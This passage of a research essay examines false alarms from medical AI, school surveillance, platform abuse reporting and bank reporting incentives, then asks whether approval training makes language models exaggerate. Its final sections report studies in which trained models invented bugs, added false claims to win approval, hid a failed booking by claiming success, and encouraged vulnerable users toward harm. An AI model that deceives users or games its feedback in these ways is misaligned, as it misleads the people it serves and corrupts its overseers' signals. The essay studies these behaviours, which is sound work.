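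*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* reports the opposite tendency on a different task. Ten models and 108 early-career clinicians rated 100 possible symptoms and other signs in three simulated psychiatric interviews, and an expert panel provided the reference ratings. The clinicians tended to infer symptoms that were not there, while the models more often chose "not assessable". The models worked from transcripts and the clinicians watched recordings, which explains some of the difference. But even on items that could be rated from a transcript alone, the models chose "not assessable" 19.4% of the time and the clinicians 11.4%.

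The answer format may explain much of the contrast. Sarma and colleagues asked for a list of disorders with no explicit option to say the evidence was insufficient, whereas the interview ratings included that option for every item. The interview study also used some newer models, including GPT-5.1, which could also explain the improvement.

Long lists cause trouble with treatment too. *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports an August 2023 experiment in which actors presented nine common diseases to ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, three times each. It suggested at least one appropriate medicine in 22 of 27 consultations and at least one unnecessary or harmful medicine in 23. That model is long obsolete, but the result illustrates how adding suggestions can make an answer more likely to include the right one, but also a needless one.

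### More cancers found in Swedish breast screening

The effect of AI on overdiagnosis is hard to see because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a successful detection. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden illustrates this problem. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first four results in the table. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*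 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the last result, which covers cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the final screening.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for more tests | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
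| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |

The group that received AI-supported screening had 83 more recalls than the comparison group. Of these, 76 led to a cancer diagnosis and seven were false alarms, so AI support added almost no exaggeration, if that means false findings. The radiologists also needed 44% fewer readings.

Radiologists were partly responsible for the trial's result. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1.2% of those screened, unless the finding was an obvious false positive, and they recalled only 38.9% of that group. Because the trial measured software and radiologists working together, it does not show how many false alarms the software would raise alone.

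The 76 additional cancers may not all have needed treatment. After an earlier MASAI report, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed to the increase in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and that screening may overdiagnose. The expert asked for a breakdown by grade, which indicates how aggressive the cells appear, and Hernström and colleagues later provided one. Low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ did not increase, with three cases in each group. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive, and some of those may be overdiagnosed. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the standard group, and finding those early is probably valuable.

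The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. Including cancers found at screening, the totals are about 420 and 355. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had so many more cancers, so most of the 65 additional diagnoses must be tumours that went undetected in the standard group. Some would have caused symptoms after more than two years, and others might never have done so. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, the standard group should catch up in later years. Part of the gap should remain if some of the tumours were harmless, unless the standard group later has AI-supported screening that finds its harmless tumours too.

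The trial's other measures cannot show whether AI increased overdiagnosis. Gommers and colleagues report that screening with AI found 80.5% of known cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. An overdiagnosed tumour counts as a cancer found, so it raises the first figure without changing specificity.

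Researchers disagree about how common overdiagnosis is, even when AI isn't involved. According to AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening*, an independent British panel estimated that 19% of the breast cancers diagnosed in women invited for screening were overdiagnosed. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* explains that estimates depend on whether researchers include in situ cancers, how long they follow the women, how they adjust for earlier diagnosis, and which group of women they use as the denominator.

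### Alarm, reassurance or neither

AI systems make different medical errors on different tasks, and the evidence does not show a general tendency to overstate problems. The models that listed too many psychiatric disorders are older than those that withheld judgment on symptoms, and the service that underrated asthma attacks also overrated sore throats. Whether a system overstates or understates a problem depends on what information it receives, what answers the format allows and how it weighs false alarms against missed problems.

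Yamin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the test of changed incentives, because it varied the stated costs for the same patients and the advice changed with them. But the costs were instructions in a prompt, not money or approval for the developer. The experiment also collected the probabilities separately, without mentioning any costs, so it shows that the threshold for referral changed but not whether pressure would distort the stated risk. Detecting that distortion would require asking for the probability and the recommendation together, varying the costs, and comparing the stated probabilities with real patients' outcomes.

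## False alarms from automated monitoring

Unlike a symptom checker, which responds only when someone describes a complaint, a monitoring system runs all day and can raise an alarm about a person nobody suspected of anything. It scores each item it receives, such as a camera image, bank transfer or student's message, by its resemblance to the danger the system is meant to detect. When a score passes a threshold, the system sends an alert, and someone decides whether to dismiss it, look into it or call the police.

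When a monitoring system runs continuously, even a tiny error rate produces regular false alarms. For example, hospital software might rescore every patient each hour for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If each score has a 0.5% chance of setting off a false alarm, a patient without sepsis who stays for four days has a 38% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.995⁹⁶). The real figure would be lower because a patient's hourly scores are not independent, but a hospital that counts errors per score will still badly underestimate how often its staff hear a false alarm.

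The organisation that runs a monitoring system usually chooses the threshold or accepts the vendor's setting, but it rarely bears the consequences of both kinds of error. If a school's gun detector misses a gun, people could die and the school's reputation would be ruined. A false alarm takes up some staff time but does the most harm to the student whom the police stop. A school that considers only the harm to itself will therefore choose a lower threshold than that student would.

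### Alarms in schools

Gaggle is a program that searches students' school accounts for signs of danger. The Associated Press obtained data on Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request, and Fortune (2025) published the analysis. In ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. The principal's office also called in students from a photography class over concerns that Gaggle had detected nudity.

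That leaves slightly more than 400 alerts that officials did not dismiss, a precision of just over a third, which is not bad for a rare danger. The figure doesn't show how many students in trouble Gaggle missed, or whether its alerts were exaggerated. Few districts could calculate this precision. According to Fortune, the companies don't disclose their false alarm rates, so the public can learn them only where schools count the false alarms themselves.

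Students in Lawrence have sued their school district in federal court. The Lawrence Journal-World reports that their complaint describes "drag-net searches" of all students' expression without any suspicion of wrongdoing. If they win damages, the district will have to compensate them for the monitoring itself, including searches that never led to an alert.

The public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, which checks images from more than 7,000 cameras for guns. If each camera gave a false alarm only once in ten years, the district would still receive about two a day (7,000 cameras / 3,650 days). East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun* describes the district's procedure. Trained staff in the district's safety department review each alert immediately. They notify the police if they validate it, and if they cancel it, nobody is supposed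 to take further action.

On a Monday evening in October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He put the bag in his pocket. He told The Baltimore Banner that minutes later, police officers pointed their guns at him and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed and searched him and found only the bag.

The human reviewers had made the right decision. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that the safety department had cancelled the alert but the principal did not know this, which led to the police becoming involved. A timeline in Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reporting, puts the alert at 7:04 p.m., the cancellation by 7:06, the principal's report at 7:17 and the arrival of the police at about 7:23. If those times are right, the principal acted on the alert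 at least eleven minutes after colleagues had rejected it.

Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen was holding it. The company and the district both said the system had worked as designed. That is a fair defence of the software if its task is to flag anything that might be a gun and let people decide whether it is one. But the design works only if everyone who saw the alert also learns what the reviewers decided, and in this case not everyone did. Police drew their guns over an alert that had started as a request to check an image, although nobody had found any new evidence.

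Afterwards the district ordered annual retraining and clarified how principals should escalate alerts after hours. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief who had called for a review, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad events have "multiple failure points". The new training addresses one of them, but it will not reduce the number of harmless objects the software flags.

Another gun detector, ZeroEyes, puts the human check earlier. The software sends a screenshot to a company employee, who alerts the school and the police only if the gun looks real (KCUR, 2025), so a principal never sees an alert that a reviewer has rejected. This check briefly delays the alert when there really is a gun, and a false alarm that the reviewer mistakenly approves still goes straight to the police.

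### Reports of child abuse material

US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes reports on to the police. In May 2024, the U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended this duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement. It also raised the maximum fines for failing to report:

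| | Old maximum | New maximum, at least 100 million monthly users | New maximum, smaller platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | $150,000 | $850,000 | $600,000 |
| Later failures | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $850,000 |

The Act contains no fine for a report that is false or useless.

Amazon is the most extreme example of over-reporting. It scans public web data for abuse material before using the data to train AI models. Amazon says it detected 1,098,047 possible cases in 2025 and reported them all to NCMEC. Its staff later reviewed the reports and confirmed only 4,376, or one in 251. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671.

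Amazon's tool made these mistakes without using a language model. It computed a digital fingerprint, called a hash, for each file and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images. Such a tool can accept near matches as well as exact ones, and someone has to decide how close a match must be. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) said that the company had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that this produced a high percentage of false positives.

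Amazon scanned billions of items, and the tool wrongly flagged few of them, about one in 1,800 even if the total was only two billion. But genuine matches would then have been much rarer, at about two items in a million. That explains why so few of the reports were genuine, but it does not justify sending them unchecked. A random sample of 500 reports would have contained about two genuine cases, so a few reviewers could have found the problem in a day.

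Reviewing all the reports at ten seconds each would have taken about 3,050 hours. In 2025, Amazon chose the threshold and left the review to the recipients, who lacked the information to do it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises a letter in which NCMEC assessed reports from eight large companies. None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports was actionable, because none identified a location or a suspect. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user. The police therefore could not act even on the 4,376 genuine cases.

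The reports also distorted a public statistic. NCMEC counts reports connected with generative AI, and it included Amazon's because the company had found the material in AI training data. Amazon's reports made up nearly three quarters of the 1.5 million in that category for 2025. The total for 2024 had been 67,000, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Many readers thought the increase came from AI-generated abuse images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that the New York Times corrected an article to say that its figure of 485,000 reports also included attempts to create such images. The correction still left out that most of the reports were supposed matches with known images. NCMEC's breakdown for 2025 lists just over 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material.

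Amazon (2026) told the committee in April that it had retracted the false reports, supplied web addresses for the confirmed cases where it had them, and added filters to its detection process. By August, it also had people confirm each detection from the public web before reporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

The complaints about Meta, which submitted nearly 11 million reports in 2025, are less clear-cut. NCMEC found problems of quality and consistency in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, and the police could not pursue many of them. Some were false positives from a classifier that looks for children posing as adults. Others were duplicates or showed violence unrelated to child abuse.

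Meta (2026) replied in May that it had used the age classifier for years and that the problem was how its reports presented the results. Investigators had told the company that the reports did not explain why it believed a self-declared adult was a child, which left them without enough to persuade a judge to authorise a records request. Meta rewrote the explanation, added text from users' profiles and included at least 30 messages from each reported conversation. In December 2025 it also began marking reports in which the classifier suspects a minor but the user claims to be an adult and never admits otherwise. The mark does not change the threshold, but it makes the reports less exaggerated because readers can see how weak the evidence of age is.

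Meta attributed some of the excess to causes outside the company. It wrote that the REPORT Act had helped drive a surge in enticement reports from 2024 onwards. In September 2025 it agreed a separate category with NCMEC for less serious sexual conversations, so that these would not go directly to police task forces. NCMEC's software sent them there anyway, because of a coding error that Meta discovered in January 2026. Meta says that fixing the error cut its reports to the task forces, excluding those about abuse images, by about 45%. If so, nearly half of those reports were ones Meta had already labelled as lower priority. The violent content came from a fault in how Meta bundled files, which it says it has fixed.

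A report can be unusable without being false. The police could not act on more than 90% of the reports from X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, because the reports contained too little information about the user. X.AI later resubmitted all of them with more detail. In a letter asking NCMEC for newer data, Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes NCMEC as saying that some reports from 2024 contained "so little information" that it could not tell which police force should receive them (Grassley, 2026). TikTok's problem was closer to exaggeration, since it routinely reported content that had nothing to do with child abuse. According to the committee's summary of the replies, TikTok first told NCMEC that it had other priorities and could not say when it would fix this, but later promised the committee several improvements within 60 days.

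Some of these companies also reported too little. NCMEC found that Roblox often failed to report groups that push children into harming themselves, and that Meta failed eleven times to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Amazon gives NCMEC millions of dollars in computing credits, and Meta has funded one of its services. This support gives NCMEC a reason to soften its complaints, so it is little reason to think NCMEC overstated them.

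### The crying-wolf model

The economist Előd Takáts studied one-sided penalties in banking, where the law requires banks to report suspicious transfers. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) argues that very high fines for missed cases make banks also report transfers that are less suspicious, so the reports can carry less information even though there are more of them. An earlier working paper, Takáts (2006), gives the mathematics.

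In the model, a bank decides whether to pay for checking a transfer. A check gives it an imperfect signal, high or low, and the bank then decides whether to report. The authorities can see whether the bank filed a report but not how suspicious it was, and they choose how hard to investigate. If they uncover laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine. Its only cost for reporting an honest customer is the cost of writing the report.

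Suppose, in a small version of the model with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering. The bank's check gives a high signal for 90 of those and for 90 of the 900 honest ones. Half of the 180 suspicious transfers are therefore laundering, compared with only 10 of the other 820 (1.2%). Because of the model's investigation costs, the authorities investigate each group at a rate proportional to its share of laundering. Suppose that when the bank reports exactly the suspicious transfers, the authorities investigate 80% of them and about 2% of the rest. Those 160 investigations catch 72 of the 100 launderers.

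A check costs the bank $20 and a report costs $100. If the bank doesn't report an unsuspicious transfer, it pays the fine only if the transfer is laundering (1.22%) and the authorities investigate it (1.95%), a combined chance of about 0.024%. Not reporting is therefore cheaper as long as the fine is below $100 / 0.00024, or roughly $420,000. Above that, the bank saves money by reporting everything. The authorities then know no more than if it had reported nothing, so they choose their 160 investigations at random.

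| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Investigations | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Checks nothing | 0 | 160 | 16 |
| $22,000 to $420,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 180 | 160 | 72 |
| Above $420,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 160 | 16 |

At the lower limit, a fine of about $22,000, paying for checks becomes cheaper than risking the penalty. The upper limit falls if the authorities look harder at unreported transfers, because failing to report becomes riskier. Takáts concludes that fines should go down when laundering becomes more harmful, since the authorities will then be investigating more anyway.

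Charging for reports also solves the problem. With a fine of $500,000, not reporting an unsuspicious transfer costs the bank $119 on average, so it files a $100 report instead. A $20 fee raises the cost of a report to $120, and the bank goes back to reporting only the 180 suspicious transfers. Takáts suggests that the government could return the fees to the banking industry, because they are meant to change behaviour, not raise money.

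The evidence for the model is suggestive. Fines from FinCEN, the US agency that receives the reports, grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions increased by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not a transaction looked suspicious. But the attacks of September 2001 changed the priorities of banks, police and prosecutors all at once, so these trends are not enough to isolate the effect of fines.

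*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found contrary evidence when it examined Italian banks' reports before and after official inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with some kind of intervention, but the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure to report therefore does not always dilute the information. In the model's terms, these banks may have been below the useful range of penalties, where more pressure improves their checks. An inspection, unlike a fine for missed cases, also lets the authority examine how a bank selects its reports.

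### How well the model fits the platforms

The penalties for platforms are one-sided, like those for banks, but the U.S. Code limits them to a provider that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report, so an innocent miss is not penalized. A platform that never scans its files will rarely know of anything to report, so a higher fine might even discourage scanning. Once a scan has produced a list of possible matches, however, the safest course is to forward the whole list. Amazon's conduct fits that incentive. The company said it wanted to avoid missing abuse material and did not mention fines, which are small for a company of its size. Public blame for a missed case probably mattered more.

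The national figures cannot settle the matter, because changes in the law and in how companies report also affect them. NCMEC recorded 158% more enticement reports and 323% more trafficking reports in 2025 than in 2024. But the REPORT Act had raised the fines and made these reports compulsory, and the new duty alone would have increased their number. Total reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, then rose to 21.3 million in 2025. Souras, testifying for NCMEC, said a drop was expected because Meta had begun to bundle reports of the same viral image.

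Later events offer some support for Takáts's remedy. In April 2026, Grassley opened an inquiry and published NCMEC's criticisms of each company. In August, NCMEC wrote that reporting had "significantly improved" at all eight companies. The inquiry did not change the fines for failing to report, but by embarrassing companies over poor reports, it gave them a reason to avoid filing such reports, much as a reporting fee would. Grassley's office has an interest in taking credit for the improvement, and Meta and X.AI had made some of their changes in 2025, before the inquiry began. But Amazon announced its retraction two weeks after receiving Grassley's letter.

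Automation makes it harder to set a fine that leads banks to report selectively. In the numerical example, such a fine exists only if checking a transfer costs no more than 7.2 times as much as reporting it. If software writes reports for $1 each while a proper check still costs $20, no fine will work. If both costs fall to a hundredth of their old level, the useful range of fines shrinks to between about $216 and $4,200, and a $22,000 fine that used to produce careful reports now leads the bank to report every customer. Takáts warned in 2006 that cheaper technology could have this effect and recommended higher reporting fees in response.

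The whole result depends on all reports looking alike, but software could also score them by how suspicious they are. If the bank reported all 1,000 transfers but marked the 180 suspicious ones, the authorities could concentrate on those and catch 72 launderers as before. The extra reports would waste time without hiding anything. Scores help only if the bank assigns them honestly, and a fine for missed cases gives it no reason to, since marking every transfer as highly suspicious is at least as safe for the bank as marking them accurately.

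An AI agent that can send messages takes over the steps that a bank or a school divides among several people. For example, an agent that keeps a small shop's accounts, with instructions never to overlook fraud, might find a $3 delivery charge that it cannot explain. It can easily email the bank's fraud department, and nobody reviews the message before it goes out. If the email gives the amount and says that the courier may have charged twice by mistake, the bank can dismiss it in seconds. If it reports a theft, the agent has presented a probable billing error as a crime, and the shop's owner may learn of it only when the bank freezes the account. Requiring the owner to approve any message to an outside authority would restore the missing review, but it would also delay the rare report that is urgent.

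## Whether training on approval teaches a model to exaggerate

Training acts on the model itself, unlike bounties and fines, which act on the people and companies that send reports. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic procedure for ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In approval training, the ratings come from people or from a second model that predicts their judgments.

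McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used approval training to produce CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that comments on errors in program code. The training had four main steps:

1. A model writes several critiques of the same piece of code.
2. Paid contractors rate and rank the critiques.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the contractors' rankings.
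4. The critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely.

The reward model, not a person, rates the critiques in step 4. If the contractors tended to favour long or alarming critiques, the reward model will have learned that preference along with their better judgments, and the critic will write more critiques of that kind even if nobody wants it to exaggerate.

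### A rater who cannot check every flaw

Suppose a rater gives a critique one point for each flaw that seems real and deducts one point for each flaw the rater recognizes as false. The rater is short of time and catches only one invented flaw in ten, so an invented flaw earns 0.8 points on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1), nearly as much as a real one. A critique that lists three real flaws scores 3 points. Adding five invented flaws raises its average score to 7.

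In general, if the rater catches an invented flaw with probability c and deducts k points for it, listing the flaw adds an average of (1 − c) − ck points to the score. That is positive whenever c is below 1 / (1 + k). With a deduction of one point, the rater would have to catch more than half of all invented flaws for listing them to lower the average score. A rater who catches one in ten would have to deduct more than nine points. Even then, listing a doubtful flaw could raise the average score. The deduction would have to be 19 points for listing a flaw to help only when the flaw is more likely real than not.

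Approval can reward exaggerated severity in the same way. Suppose a rater gives two points for a flaw labelled critical and one for a flaw labelled minor, but catches one inflated label in ten and deducts a point instead. Calling a minor flaw critical then earns 1.7 points on average (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1), while labelling it honestly earns 1.

The example assumes that raters rarely catch false claims and that they reward longer lists. Either assumption can be wrong, and OpenAI's experiment with code critics gives some idea of how often.

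### OpenAI's code critics

McAleese and colleagues expected raters to have trouble checking obscure claims, and found that contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They therefore had contractors plant subtle bugs in code before rating critiques of it, so that the contractors could easily tell whether a critique mentioned the bug they had planted. They also asked contractors whether each critique contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", and instructed them to favour accurate and concise critiques.

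On code containing errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by other contractors 63% of the time, although the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. CriticGPT's advantages, which included catching more real bugs, evidently outweighed its false claims, so the preference does not show that contractors liked the false claims themselves.

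In a second comparison, contractors preferred CriticGPT to ordinary ChatGPT 63% of the time, but this time the preferred critic invented fewer bugs. Ordinary ChatGPT had also been trained on approval, but for general conversation and with more computing power. When McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT caught more bugs and made a smaller share of false claims. Approval training on planted bugs therefore seems to have made the critic more accurate rather than more alarmist.

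After training, the critic made few claims, most of them sound, and could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. To get longer critiques, the researchers generated 28 candidates for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage the critique commented on. With a larger bonus, the critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more spurious ones. The main version of CriticGPT used a middle setting, which gave about four comments per critique. The push toward longer critiques therefore came from a bonus the researchers set, and they wrote that they did not know the best balance between real and spurious bugs. Contractors who used CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and made fewer false claims.

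The experiment did not measure severity inflation, but according to an appendix, CriticGPT "does occasionally overstate the severity of issues". In one sample, the code was supposed to open a file only if it was inside a permitted folder. CriticGPT found a real way around the check, but it also warned that opening the file in read-only mode could create "unintended vulnerabilities", though read-only access is normally the safer choice.

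Most of the training code contained a planted bug, so the critic had little practice in reporting that nothing was wrong. This could lead it to raise false objections to sound work. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic named a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered its rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic was therefore good at finding overlooked problems, but about three quarters of its objections were false, minor or unpersuasive.

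In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained later. They write that they accepted somewhat fewer detected bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Under their formula, a finding is worth showing if the expected saving from a true finding exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. This counts the reader's time, which the bounty hunter's threshold left out. Suppose an uncaught bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm damages the developer's trust by the equivalent of another 10 minutes. The reviewer should then comment only if the bug is at least 21% likely to be real (15 / 70).

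Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is the company's own figure and only a rough measure of accuracy, since programmers may ignore a correct comment or make a harmless change to satisfy a false one. OpenAI used this training in two of its Codex models. The training may help explain why Codex issued so few false warnings in Li and colleagues' comparison of eleven tools, though that test used a later model.

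Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive automatic check in one case, when it serves only to train a model that writes code, because catching as many mistakes as possible then matters more than avoiding false alarms. They warn against using the same check as a product, and add that a model trained too hard to satisfy it may become overly cautious.

### Training on verified answers

Raters who cannot check reported flaws may reward invented ones. An obvious remedy is to reward only flaws that someone has verified, but the result depends on exactly what the reward covers.

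*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to find faults in mathematical proofs. Experts had scored each proof as 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors) or 1 (complete). The model wrote an analysis and gave its own score, s′, and its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' score. Scoring a proof half a point too low reduces the reward as much as scoring it half a point too high, so this reward does not favour harshness. But it depends only on the score, so if the experts gave a proof 0.5 because of a missing case, a model that gives it 0.5 because of an imaginary error in the algebra still gets the full reward.

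To close this gap, Shao and colleagues trained another model to rate whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and they multiplied the reward by that rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. The same model measured this improvement and supplied part of the reward, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model rates highly.

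In programming, automatic tests can serve as the verifier. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports how often models left a correct program unchanged when asked to debug it. Editing a correct program implies that something was wrong with it, so a low figure means the models often invented problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | Before training | Trained on tests alone | Trained with PreciseCoder's reward |
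|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 9 billion | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27 billion | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

Training on tests alone increased needless edits at every model size. Tests can confirm that an edited program works, but they don't penalise unnecessary changes. PreciseCoder's reward also measured how precise the edits were, and its models became more restrained even though their training data contained no correct programs. They still edited about half of the correct programs they were tested on.

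Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, come closest to the test of changed incentives, because they varied the reward for finding bugs and kept the task the same. They gave two small code models short Python functions, half of them correct and half with a planted error. A model always received a fixed reward for answering CORRECT. If it answered BUGGY, it also had to supply an input on which the function fails, and it was rewarded only if that input worked. Before training with these rewards, the models supplied a working input in a little over 70% of their attempts on buggy functions.

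The reward for a confirmed bug determined which way the models erred:

- When it was too low, the models learned to call most buggy programs correct, because the certain payment beat the uncertain one.
- When it was about 2.7 times the payment for CORRECT, they called correct programs correct about as often as before training.
- When it was about four times the payment for CORRECT, one model called only 45% of correct programs correct, and the other 52%.

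The false alarms at the highest reward earned the model nothing, because no input can expose a bug in a correct program. Answering CORRECT would have earned a fixed reward every time. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the false alarms to spillover. Training that makes a model more likely to call one program buggy also makes it more likely to call similar programs buggy, and when the reward is high enough, this effect outweighs what the model learns from the correct programs. Exaggeration can therefore arise in training even if false reports fool nobody and are never rewarded.

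The error rate on correct programs does not depend on the base rate, so this is good evidence that the incentive produced a systematic bias. But the evidence is limited because the models are far smaller than commercial ones, the functions are only a few lines long, and the reward came from a program rather than from anyone's approval. A reader could also expose each false alarm by running the suggested input.

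Other work on critics also finds errors in both directions. *Critique-RL* (2025) rewarded critics indirectly, according to whether another model's answers improved after it read their comments. Some critics became too conservative and encouraged the other model to keep its answers. Others became too aggressive, and the other model corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones. *ReCrit* (2026) therefore penalises turning a right answer into a wrong one as heavily as it rewards the reverse. A longer critique is not necessarily padded. In *RefCritic* (2025), one critic's output grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens (pieces of words) during training, and the trained critic located errors better than most earlier methods.

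Developers can also bias a system toward reporting problems after it has been trained. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a system that examines each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight examinations find no fault. This turns occasional false alarms into frequent ones, as does keeping the highest severity grade from several scans. The rule may be sensible for difficult mathematics, where a single examination easily misses a subtle error.

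### Optimising for sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models are trained to win an audience's approval. They used two open models with eight billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign message or social media post, based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and events for false or harmful claims. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

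| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary gives relative changes, which sound more dramatic than absolute ones. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, a larger increase of about 32 posts, but Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter on the same task. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

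The pattern only partly held when El and Zou described the simulated audience by traits such as age and income instead of by biography. On average, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18%, but disinformation in campaign messages did not change. Real people shared the simulated audience's taste to some extent, choosing the trained Llama's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

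El and Zou's experiment supports the general idea that competition for approval can make some models less truthful, but it provides little evidence about whether they would exaggerate problems. El and Zou did not measure problem reports, and false claims can make things sound worse or better. One trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80, which overstates a danger. Another made a product more attractive by claiming that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

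*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a different Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One of its four settings involves a kind of problem report. A user asks the model to book a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the model learned to hide it, often by claiming that the booking had succeeded.

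The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model being trained from learning to falsely claim success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The doubt about the weather is the closest thing to an exaggerated problem in either study, and it concealed a real problem, the failed booking.

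In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Only 2% of the users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

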